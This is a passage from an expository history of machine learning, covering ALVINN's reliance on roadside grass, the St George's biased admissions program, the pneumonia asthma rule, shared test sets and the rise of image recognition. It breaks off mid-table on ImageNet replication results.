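The artificial pictures introduced another shortcut. Moving a picture sideways leaves an empty strip at one edge, which the program at first filled by copying the nearest visible piece of ground. This stretched any painted line that met the edge into a horizontal smear. A bigger shift made a longer smear and also required sharper steering, so the network learned to steer by the length of the smear. Real roads have no smears, so the network drove badly on them. Pomerleau then filled the strip by extending lines in the direction of the road, which looked natural, and the steering error on new pictures fell by 37%.

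The network also quickly lost what it had learned earlier in a lesson. If the drive ended in a long right-hand bend, pictures of the bend outweighed the earlier ones. So Pomerleau kept a stock of 200 pictures and trained on all of them in each round. Whether he replaced the oldest pictures or random ones, a long bend could still fill the stock with similar views. He then tried keeping the pictures on which the network made the largest errors, but these included moments when the driver's attention had lapsed and the label was wrong. In the end he chose which pictures to replace by keeping the stock's average steering direction as close as possible to straight ahead.

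Pomerleau compared three networks on a 100-metre stretch of path, after training that had ended in a right turn. The network trained only on camera pictures soon drove off the right side. The second, also trained on shifted pictures, stayed on the path but averaged 28.9 cm to the right of the centre. The third, trained with both the shifted pictures and the stock of earlier pictures, averaged 2.7 cm. In a separate test, the van dripped water onto the road so that he could measure its track. At 5 miles per hour, it averaged 6.9 cm from the centre with ALVINN steering and 5.7 cm with a person steering.

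### The bridge

Neither remedy dealt with changes beside the road. Pomerleau trained a network on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway and let it drive. It drove for about four miles, swerving slightly towards or away from passing cars. Then it came to a bridge, where a concrete barrier replaced the grass along the edge of the road. The van swerved sharply, and the safety driver had to take over.

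The strip between the two carriageways had been grass along the whole training stretch. It showed up as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the picture, because the program that prepared the pictures emphasized blue, and grass reflects little blue light. The further left the van was, the larger the triangle was and the more the van needed to steer right. The triangle's size was therefore an excellent guide to steering. The network came to depend on it, but the triangle disappeared on the bridge.

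Pomerleau supported this explanation in two ways. He drew the weights into each hidden unit as a picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark ones for negative. The heaviest weights were in the upper corners, and the network made little use of the middle and bottom of the image, where the road was. He also tested the network on 180 highway pictures, 32 of which had a guardrail on the left. Its average steering error on those 32 was more than twice its average for the whole set.

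Pomerleau retold the incident 25 years later for a *Nature* feature by Davide Castelvecchi, reprinted as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016). In this version, he was training a Humvee on city streets in 1991 and grabbed the wheel himself. He found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. His thesis is more reliable on the setting, since he wrote it within about a year of the event. The two accounts agree on the swerve, the bridge and the grass. Unlike the tank story, this one has a named author, a document from the time and pictures of the weights.

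Pomerleau thought that a longer drive with more bridges would not have cured the problem, because bridges are too rare to outweigh the grass. Suppose that 990 training pictures show grass and 10 show a bridge. If relying on the grass lowers the loss by 0.1 in each of the 990 and raises it by 5 in each of the 10, the total goes down by 99 and up by only 50, so a network trained to minimize the loss would still rely on the grass.

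He first tried adding random speckle to the training pictures, which often helps a network to generalize. Here the speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the network relied on the grass even more. He then imitated the changes that occur beside real roads. Three out of four times that a picture was presented, the program recoloured an existing patch or added a new one, usually near the upper corners, in shapes resembling a guardrail or a passing car. The retrained network put most of its weight on the painted line at the left of the lane. Its error on the guardrail pictures was no longer significantly higher than on the rest, and it steered the car across the bridge.

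The van's best run was 21.2 miles at an average of 45 miles per hour, a record at the time for a self-steering vehicle. It ended when the road changed width. Comparing one best run with another is weak evidence of how much the van improved, but the guardrail pictures show clearly that this particular weakness was gone. The fix depended on Pomerleau knowing that roadsides are unreliable, and it did not protect against changes he had not built in. For example, a network trained without snow could not drive in it, because snow made the road darker than its surroundings instead of lighter.

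In the mid-1990s a reporter for Time rode along a Pennsylvania highway at 88 km/h with ALVINN steering. The car lurched across both lanes and skidded onto the gravel shoulder before the graduate student Todd Jochem took the wheel. By then the researchers had a more modest near-term goal, a device to warn sleepy drivers who drifted out of their lane.

### Reading what a network has learned

A main claim of Pomerleau's thesis was that neural networks "are not just black boxes". ALVINN was an unusually favourable case for this claim because it had only four hidden units and each weight into them corresponded to one point in the camera image, so a drawing of the weights looked like a road scene. In a network trained on a narrow path, one hidden unit had positive weights in the shape of a road on the left and positive connections to the outputs for a left turn.

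Even so, the drawings were often hard to interpret. The same hidden unit also responded weakly to a road slightly right of centre. In the longer report on *ALVINN* (1989), another unit had camera weights with no obvious pattern. Only its connections to the outputs suggested that it responded to roads in three different positions.

Pomerleau therefore borrowed a method from neuroscientists, who show an animal many images and record how a single nerve cell responds. He presented roads at every combination of position and angle, recorded each hidden unit's activity, and multiplied it by the weight leading to the correct steering direction. The product measures how much the unit contributes to the right answer. In one network, two of the four hidden units nearly always suppressed the correct direction, but they suppressed the wrong directions even more strongly. Nobody could have discovered this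 by studying the correct output alone.

The method could also expose a fault before the network drove the van. Pomerleau trained a network on a road with no left turns, without adding shifted pictures. Its weights looked unremarkable, but the method showed that it would suppress the correct steering direction whenever the road bent left.

Someone still has to choose which features to vary. Changing only the position and angle of the road would not have revealed ALVINN's dependence on grass, because the roadside would have stayed the same in every test. Pomerleau acknowledged that the method needs features that vary smoothly, and that these may be harder to find in tasks such as speech recognition.

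By 2016 the networks in common use had millions of weights, and Pomerleau described ALVINN to Castelvecchi as "a poor man's version" of them. Researchers had found new ways to look inside networks, such as running a trained network in reverse to reconstruct the images that would produce a given response. They also had more reason to look after the computer scientist Jeff Clune's team showed in 2014 that networks could classify images that looked like random noise to people as familiar objects, and that the same images fooled networks trained on different data.

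Researchers disagreed about how much this mattered. Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, told Castelvecchi that people trust their own brains without knowing how they work, and that scientists should be equally relaxed about networks. That is reasonable when tests cover the conditions a network will meet, but ALVINN's first four miles on the highway, an informal test, gave little warning of what would happen at the bridge. Zoubin Ghahramani of the University of Cambridge thought that deep networks were the wrong choice for many problems where people need an answer they can interpret. For example, the law in many countries requires a bank to explain why it refused a loan.

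## Learning from records of earlier human decisions

ALVINN learned by copying people who could drive, so most of its labels were sound. Many records of human decisions are less reliable. A model trained on them, like the bank's formula trained on loan officers' approvals, repeats any prejudice they contain, and does so more faithfully as it gets better at predicting those decisions.

A label that records a real outcome can also mislead if people acted to change that outcome. Hospital files show which patients died, but doctors gave the most care to the patients who worried them most, and that care saved some of them. A model trained on the files predicts the risk of death under the usual treatment, but a doctor deciding whether a patient can safely go home needs to know the risk without that treatment. Testing the model on held-out records from the same files would not reveal the difference.

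### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to sort applications. Assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms alone, and about 70% of those who reached an interview received an offer, so this first screening mattered most. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen mainly wanted to save time but also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

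He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants and wrote rules to imitate them. The medical editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that by 1979, after modifications, the program's results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

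Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, had written several letters to the dean asking how the school selected students. By his own account, written more than thirty years later, he found out by chance in November 1986, when he passed an open office door and saw William Evans, a junior administrator, entering applications. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the applicant to a non-white woman, the score became 37. Evans explained that the man would get an interview and the woman would not.

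The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties, which supports Collier's memory of the numbers. IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, but in Collier's account a higher score was worse.

While Collier was still in the office, Franglen came in. Collier told him that the program was illegal and had to stop, and Franglen replied, "It used to be worse". Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke then reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination.

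At least one manager at the school had heard about the problem two years before Collier did. Evans complained in 1984, and Collier quotes an internal memo in which Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that the school later said it had no idea race was part of the program, and that nobody had raised this when staff reviewed it. According to IEEE Spectrum, however, reviewers noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, and Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal.

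The commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, but equivalent to 12% of the roughly 500 interviews the school held each year. The commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school. The school accepted the finding, scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down.

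### What agreement with the panel could show

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced bias already present in the school's selection. Franglen's test could not have revealed that bias, because it treated the panel's gradings as the right answers. It would also have given a fairer program a lower score. Suppose the panel turned down 60 of 2,000 applicants only because of their sex or name. If a program selected those 60 for interview and left out 60 others to make room, its decisions would differ from the panel's for 120 applicants. Its agreement with the panel would fall by six percentage points, and anyone tuning it to match the panel would treat the improvement as an error.

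The figure of 90–95% is also hard to interpret because sources describe it differently. IEEE Spectrum describes it as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed. If so, a program that rejected everyone would have scored about 75%. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a program that gave everyone the same score would get no credit.

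Even if the program was no more biased than the panel on average, it may have changed how the bias was spread among applicants. Human assessors differ, so an applicant with a foreign name might have got a fair-minded one, but the program penalized every such applicant. That consistency also made the discrimination easy to prove, because Collier could change two entries and see the score change. The same test would not work on a panel, because its members would remember the applicant.

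### Why the school's student numbers looked good

St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School. Younge attributes this to clearing, the process by which British universities fill their remaining places after school examination results come out. Of the non-Caucasian students at St George's, 37% had entered through clearing, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. Students who entered this way had earned the grades and were admitted whether or not the program had selected them for interview.

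The school's student numbers therefore hid the problem. The commission recommended that the national application form include a question about racial origin, because the share of minority students means little unless the share among applicants is also known. It made several other recommendations:

- Everyone who takes part in selection should find out what a program used for it contains.
- Schools should train selectors to recognize and avoid discrimination.
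- No one person should have sole responsibility for any stage.

Four days after the report came out, a government minister told Parliament that there was no evidence of general discrimination against women, who made up almost half of enrolments in higher education. Hansard (1988), the parliamentary record, gives no figure for how many women had applied, so the minister's argument had the same weakness as the school's. The admissions bodies began recording applicants' race in 1990.

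Scrapping the program did not settle whether human selectors were fair. Russell and Laurance (1998) report a study of 12,000 applications made in 1997, in which 18 of 27 medical schools appeared to disadvantage minority applicants. Most of those schools had never been accused of using such a program.

### Was it machine learning?

Lowry and Macpherson, writing at the time, say that the developer wrote the program after studying his colleagues' choices. It was therefore not machine learning, if that term means that a program sets its own behaviour from examples. Later accounts often describe it in modern terms. The Eticas Foundation writes that it was "trained from a sample data set of past screenings", and Boing Boing's *algorithms in college admissions could make discrimination worse* (2025) also calls it trained. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 43* presents it as an AI system.

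The program still closely resembled machine learning. It had features, weights and a label (the panel's grading), and Franglen reduced the disagreement between the program's results and the panel's gradings by hand, as training does automatically. If he had fitted a formula to the same forms by least squares, the formula would probably have included similar penalties. The main difference is that he could then have remained unaware of them. The program he wrote had an entry for race, and his remark to Collier suggests that he knew its effect. St George's is therefore a good example of how labels pass on old decisions, though it is doubtful that the outcome was unintended.

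### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care costs less and patients are usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died in hospital. The methods learned from 9,847 patients, using up to 46 features such as age, breathing rate and blood tests. For each method, the researchers then counted the deaths among the held-out patients it had rated safest.

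The methods performed almost equally well. Of the roughly 30% of patients each method rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The error rates of any two methods differed by no more than one percentage point, whether the group was the safest tenth or the safest 60%. One of the eight methods, logistic regression, uses a weighted sum to predict the logit of the risk. Google's flu formula also used the logit. Cooper and colleagues calculated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and another method would require about 450,000 patients on average.

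Another method produced rules that a person could read. One rule, for example, rated patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and had more than a certain level of oxygen in their blood. The doctors wanted no more than about 1% of the patients rated low-risk to die. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, pursued this by giving the two possible mistakes different costs:

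| Cost of rating a patient who died as low-risk, relative to rating a survivor as high-risk | Patients rated low-risk | Deaths among them | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.9% | 9.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 3.0% | 74% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 1.0% | 45% |

The last set of rules made the most mistakes overall but came closest to what the doctors wanted. It rated many survivors as high-risk, which might mean unnecessary hospital stays, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients it rated low-risk had died.

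### The rule about asthma

The rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious additional danger. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the researchers asked the doctors about the rule. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals probably admitted most pneumonia patients with asthma at once, some of them to intensive care, and treated them aggressively. People with asthma also probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier.

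Neither of the project's papers from the 1990s states the rule, although both list asthma as a feature. The story comes from Caruana's later accounts. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with asthma usually went directly to intensive care, while *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reports that all of them received aggressive care. Caruana says the explanation began as the doctors' best guess, and he cites no measurements of the care these patients received. The pattern itself is better established, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same records with a different method.

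How dangerous the rule was depends on whether early arrival or intensive care accounts for more of the patients' advantage. Someone who comes to hospital early may really be less ill, and would keep part of that advantage if a doctor sent them home, but would lose the benefit of intensive care.

### How treatment reverses the pattern

An invented example shows how a dangerous condition can look protective. Suppose that patients with asthma have a 15% risk of dying under ordinary care and that aggressive treatment cuts it to 5%. Other patients have a risk of 11%. If every patient with asthma gets the aggressive treatment, the records show this:

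| | Risk under ordinary care | Risk in the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with asthma | 15% | 5% |
| Other patients | 11% | 11% |

A model trained on these records correctly predicts that 50 of every 1,000 patients with asthma will die, and a held-out test from the same hospitals confirms it. If doctors then withhold the aggressive treatment because of this prediction, 150 of every 1,000 will die.

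The reversal does not require that every patient with asthma get the treatment. If a share q of them do, the recorded risk is

15% − q × 10%

The recorded risk falls below 11% when q exceeds 40%. If 70% get the treatment, the recorded risk is 8%, which makes asthma look protective.

In a logistic regression with asthma as its only feature, the weight is the difference between the two groups' logits:

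weight from the records = logit(0.05) − logit(0.11) = −0.85

weight under ordinary care = logit(0.15) − logit(0.11) = +0.36

More records from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of −0.85 more precise. To learn the other weight, researchers would need to know what happens to patients with asthma who do not get the special treatment.

Cooper and colleagues knew that their records were limited to hospital patients. They wrote that using the predictions required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal data would come from a trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random, but they judged this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They proposed instead to test a finished model by giving it to some doctors and not to others, and planned to use another collection of records that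 included patients treated at home. Their assumption could fail for patients with asthma.

### Why the researchers did not use the network

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but that the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. They measure accuracy as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. On one set of records, this was 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was about 0.02, so choosing logistic regression sacrificed little accuracy there.

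Logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma too, for example by retraining it without those patients. But they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received extra care, and doctors relying on the network might then have sent them home.

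Caruana and colleagues were certain that the network had learned the asthma pattern, but they do not say whether they checked. They could have tested it as Collier tested the admissions program, by changing only the entry for asthma and comparing the predictions. This test works on any model, however complicated, but someone first has to suspect the right feature. The rule-learning program's output gave the researchers reason to suspect asthma, but it included no such rule for chest pain.

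### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate function of each feature, plus functions of a few pairs:

logit(risk) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Unlike a single weight, a function f can rise, level off or fall as its feature changes. A doctor can look at each function as a graph. For example, the graph for temperature is low in the normal range, and a fever above 41.5°C adds a full point or more. If a patient's risk is otherwise 10%, a logit of about −2.2, one extra point raises the risk to 23%.

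The model had 46 functions of single features and ten of pairs. On the same ranking measure, it scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It showed the asthma pattern immediately and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care.

The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result from a blood test for kidney function, perhaps because doctors do not usually order the test for people who seem healthy. If so, the model was using doctors' judgments as a feature. The records can't confirm this, because the database stored normal and missing results in the same way.

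An expert can repair the asthma function by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented example, setting it to zero would give patients with asthma the same predicted risk as everyone else, 11%, which is safer than 5% but still below the true 15%. The expert has to use medical knowledge to decide how much higher the graph should go, because the records don't contain that information.

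Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less reliable. The 2015 paper lists it as one way to repair a network, but in 2017 Caruana wrote that removing such features does not solve the problem. One likely reason is that other features carry some of the same information. The pneumonia records include wheezing, for example, so a model retrained without asthma could learn that wheezing is protective. Caruana advised keeping the feature in the data and editing the finished model.

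The asthma pattern should be corrected if doctors will use the model to decide whom to admit. But Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep it, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

Readability has limits as well. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital, but its more than 4,000 terms were too many for anyone to examine carefully. Even in a short model, a reader has to know what to expect to notice a strange graph. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted common medical knowledge. A wrong pattern that matched the doctors' expectations would have been much harder to spot.

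### Screening job applicants

Hiring records have the same weakness as admissions records. In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the project, that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for rating job applicants. Its developers had trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Engineers corrected it for these terms but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates. The program had learned from the résumés to penalize words that could indicate a woman, whereas at St George's the penalty for being a woman had been entered explicitly.

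One proposed remedy for college admissions is to learn what predicts success separately for each group of applicants. Boing Boing correctly objects that the usual measures of success, such as grades and earnings, themselves reflect unequal opportunities. The remedy would nonetheless help against a flat penalty like the one at St George's, because taking 15 points from every member of a group does not change how its members rank against each other. The school would still have to decide how many people to interview from each group.

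Employers can also leave the final decision to a person. Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) by asking 528 people to choose among applicants for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, the participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They were not filling real jobs, and recruiters with more at stake might be more careful. But if an employer trained its next program on choices like these, the labels would look like independent human judgments while reproducing the earlier program's bias.

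## Shared test sets and the rise of image recognition

Franglen tested the St George's admissions program against his own school's gradings, so nobody could compare it with another school's method. Laboratories that built machines to read letters and digits had the same difficulty in the 1950s and 1960s, because each reported its machine's error rate on its own set of characters.

Reading characters was the main test problem in a field called pattern recognition. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tried to get a computer to tell printed As from Os. They chose this task because they thought recognising straight lines was too simple and recognising faces too complicated. Their method put each picture through a sequence of operations and calculated a number from the result. A sequence was useful if the numbers for As differed consistently from those for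 Os, whatever the letters' size, position or angle. They looked for useful sequences by trial and error. The labelled examples determined what counted as an A, so nobody had to define an ideal one.

This dependence on examples made results hard to compare. According to Mendon-Plasek, a program that worked well on one collection of characters would do poorly on another. John Munson of the Stanford Research Institute, whose system read 80% of handwritten characters correctly, warned that such figures depended on how each group had collected, scanned and cleaned its data.

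### Putting a price on mistakes

In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, applied Wald's decision theory to character recognition by treating the reading of a character as a choice between statistical hypotheses. The designer assigns a loss to every possible mistake, and the machine makes the decision with the smallest expected loss. In Chow's example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may matter less than reading it as a 9.

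Suppose a wrong digit costs 10 and refusing to read a character costs 1. A smudged character has a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 9:

expected loss of answering 4 = 0.3 × 10 = 3

expected loss of answering 9 = 0.7 × 10 = 7

loss of refusing = 1

The machine should refuse to answer, although 4 is the most likely answer. The theory also gave the best performance any machine could reach with given measurements. But it required the probability of each measurement for each character. These probabilities were hard to obtain, and Mendon-Plasek reports that many engineers ignored the theory until the early 1970s. Two laboratories using different characters would still have had different results.

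### Highleyman's punch cards

In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs collected the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 writers, 1,800 characters in all. They scanned each character as a 12-by-12 grid of black or white points and stored it on punch cards. They then used the characters to test a method for which Woody Bledsoe and a colleague had reported 78.4% accuracy. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), a history of such comparisons, reports that the method's accuracy on the new characters was 19.6%.

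Bledsoe asked for the cards, set the method's weights on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. Hardt and Recht think this may have been the first held-out test in machine learning. Other groups also tried the characters:

| Method | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Bledsoe's method, adjusted to the new data | about 60% |
| Copying the label of the most similar training character | 47.5% |
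| Chow's method | 41.7% |
| Perceptron-type method with 84 edge features | 31.7% |
| People, in an informal test | 15.7% |

The last row shows that people misread about one character in six, so a perfect score was out of reach, and bad handwriting or coarse scanning may have caused roughly half of the best machine's errors.

Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, and called the data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Orr and Kang probably overstate the data's influence when they regard this as the moment a research community formed around a shared test. Hardt and Recht estimate that fewer than twenty copies existed, and write that hardly anyone remembered the data by the time shared tests became common in the late 1980s.

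### Public training data, a hidden test and one score

The later practice of sharing test sets came more from a funding problem. By the mid-1980s, American agencies had paid for many AI projects that did not produce the promised results. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, restarted funding for speech recognition on new terms. Every group would work on the same task with the same training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had no entry of its own, would score the results on test data it had kept back.

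One participant compared being tested twice a year to being in first grade again. But the scores let funders follow progress without having to trust the researchers, and researchers could quickly find out whether a change had helped. Some who had objected to the tests were soon testing their own programs every hour.

TIMIT, one of the program's collections, has recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. About 70% were men, and 578 of the 630 were white. Only 11 were Black women, so a speech recognition system could fail on all of them and lose less than two percentage points of its overall score.

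Researchers working on other problems got shared data in 1987, when David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets and offering them online. Fisher's iris dataset became the most popular. By 1995, critics were complaining that the collection encouraged dull papers about tiny improvements.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, dates from the 1990s. NIST had issued training digits written by Census Bureau employees and test digits written by high school students, whose writing was harder to read. Christopher Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun mixed the two groups to make a training set of 60,000 digits and a test set, which researchers use in a 10,000-digit version. Mixing made the test a fairer comparison of methods, but the test no longer measured whether a program trained on the employees' writing could read the students'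 writing.

Companies adopted the format too. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own. Netflix showed entrants their scores on half of the hidden ratings and used the other half to choose the winner. The entry that won in 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and by then the company was streaming films and could see what people watched.

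### Trees, boosting and support vector machines

LeCun kept a public list of MNIST results. These are some of the entries from February 1999:

| Method | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sums of the pixels | 12.0% |
| Comparison with the most similar training digits | 5.0% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.95% |
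| Boosted LeNet-4, with distorted copies of the digits | 0.7% |

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so once it has learned to detect a stroke in one corner, it can detect that stroke anywhere. These networks did best on digits, but on many other problems the leading methods of the 1990s came from statistics and learning theory.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions, like the one Hand fitted to bank loans. To build one, the computer tries many possible questions, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats the process within each resulting group. For the four borrowers at the start, "Is income above 27?" separates everyone who repaid from everyone who did not. A tree that keeps growing can end up with a separate branch for every training case, which amounts to memorizing them, so programmers limit its size.

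Boosting, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the mid-1990s, combines many weak rules. After each rule, the method gives more importance to the cases that the rule got wrong. Suppose a first rule misclassifies three of ten equally important cases, an error ε of 0.3. Boosting raises the importance of each of the three from 1/10 to 1/6 and lowers that of the other seven to 1/14, so the two groups now count equally. A second rule must therefore do something different to beat guessing. In the final vote, each rule has the weight

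½ × ln((1 − ε)/ε)

which is 0.42 here and would be zero for a rule that was right half the time.

Support vector machines improve on the perceptron, which stops at the first boundary it finds that separates the classes. For example, if one class contains the points (0, 1) and (1, 1) and another contains (3, 3) and (4, 3), the vertical line x₁ = 2 and the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 4 both separate them.

| Point | Class | Distance from x₁ = 2 | Distance from x₁ + x₂ = 4 |
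| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | first | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| (1, 1) | first | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| (3, 3) | second | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| (4, 3) | second | 2.00 | 2.12 |

The margin is the distance from the line to the nearest point, 1.00 for the vertical line and 1.41 for the diagonal. A support vector machine chooses the diagonal because it has the widest margin of any line. The wider margin lets a new point differ somewhat from the old ones without landing on the wrong side. Only the two nearest points, the support vectors, determine the line, so moving (4, 3) further away doesn't change it.

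The same method can draw curved boundaries by adding products of features, much as a "both on" unit made exclusive-or solvable for the perceptron. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit has about 16 billion products of up to four pixels, too many to list. But the method needs only a measure of similarity between pairs of pictures. To calculate it, the computer multiplies matching pixels, adds the results and 1, and raises the total to the fourth power. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues at Bell Labs developed this combination of method and similarity measure between 1992 and 1995. Training also had one best solution that the computer could reliably find, which backpropagation did not guarantee.

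### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman, a statistician who had helped develop decision trees, thought most of the profession was ignoring these methods. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he divided statisticians into two cultures. One assumes a formula for how nature produces the data and then estimates the formula's weights. The other treats nature as a black box and judges a method by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and argued that its conclusions were often about the formula rather than nature, especially when nobody had checked how well the formula predicted.

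One of Breiman's examples used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Logistic regression was wrong about who would survive 17.4% of the time. Random forests, his method of combining the votes of many randomly varied decision trees, were wrong 12.3% of the time. Logistic regression therefore did only slightly better than predicting survival for every patient, which would have been wrong 20.6% of the time.

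The journal printed replies with the essay. David Cox answered that statistical work should begin with a question about the world, not a set of data. He wrote that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as the effect of reducing the medical use of X-rays, and that these predictions require some understanding of the underlying process. Bradley Efron said the essay looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle", though he granted that it made important points. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones at first. The Post Office can use any program that reads addresses, he wrote, but a doctor studying hepatitis also wants to understand the disease.

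Breiman was right to test predictions on held-out data, and image recognition soon gave his approach its greatest success. Cox pointed out that such a test doesn't show whether a model will still predict well when conditions change. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective predicted held-out deaths well, but would have failed once doctors acted on it.

### AlexNet

ImageNet, a much larger collection than MNIST, takes its categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words. Its makers searched for each noun on the photo site Flickr and paid about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries to confirm which pictures matched. A yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 used 1,000 of the categories, including 118 dog breeds. A program could give five answers for each picture and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect.

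In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8%, so the older approach had stopped improving.

Convolution and backpropagation were both more than twenty years old. Several other things had changed:

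- The training data had 1.2 million labelled pictures, enough to set the network's 60 million weights usefully.
- Two graphics processors, chips made for video games, trained it in under a week.
- Its hidden units computed max(0, s) from their weighted sum s. The S-shaped curve has a slope of at most 0.25, so an error passing back through five layers shrinks to at most 0.25⁵, or a thousandth, before the weights are counted. The new function has a slope of 1 wherever s is positive.
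- The researchers trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, and randomly switched off half of the units in two layers at each step, which made memorization harder.

The winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger part of ImageNet. A single network had an error rate of about 18%, far below the runner-up's, so averaging explains only a small part of the lead.

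By 2015 researchers were announcing error rates below the human figure of 5.1%, which came from one person who had practised on 500 pictures. A second person, with less practice, got 12% wrong. Hardt and Recht describe a later and more careful comparison, in which only models from 2020 matched the best human labeller. Much of the models' supposed advantage had come from telling dog breeds apart. On the 590 categories that were objects, the same labeller had an error rate below 1% and beat every model.

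### Can a test set wear out?

Thousands of researchers used the same ImageNet and MNIST test pictures for years and kept whatever changes to their models raised the score. Richard Duda and Peter Hart had warned against this in their 1973 textbook, calling it "training on the testing data".

A shared test set can mislead even when its labels stay secret. As an extreme case, suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. About half the sheets will score slightly above 50% by luck. If the person keeps those sheets and answers each question by their majority vote, the combined sheet will score about 71%, because the small lucky advantages add up. On new questions, it will still be right half the time. In general, k submissions to a test with n cases can inflate a score by an amount that grows with √(k/n). If all k submissions had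 been fixed in advance, the possible error would grow only with √((ln k)/n), which is far smaller.

To find out whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr by following the original procedure. They scored each model by its first answer alone:

| Model | Accuracy on old pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
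| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model on the old pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% |
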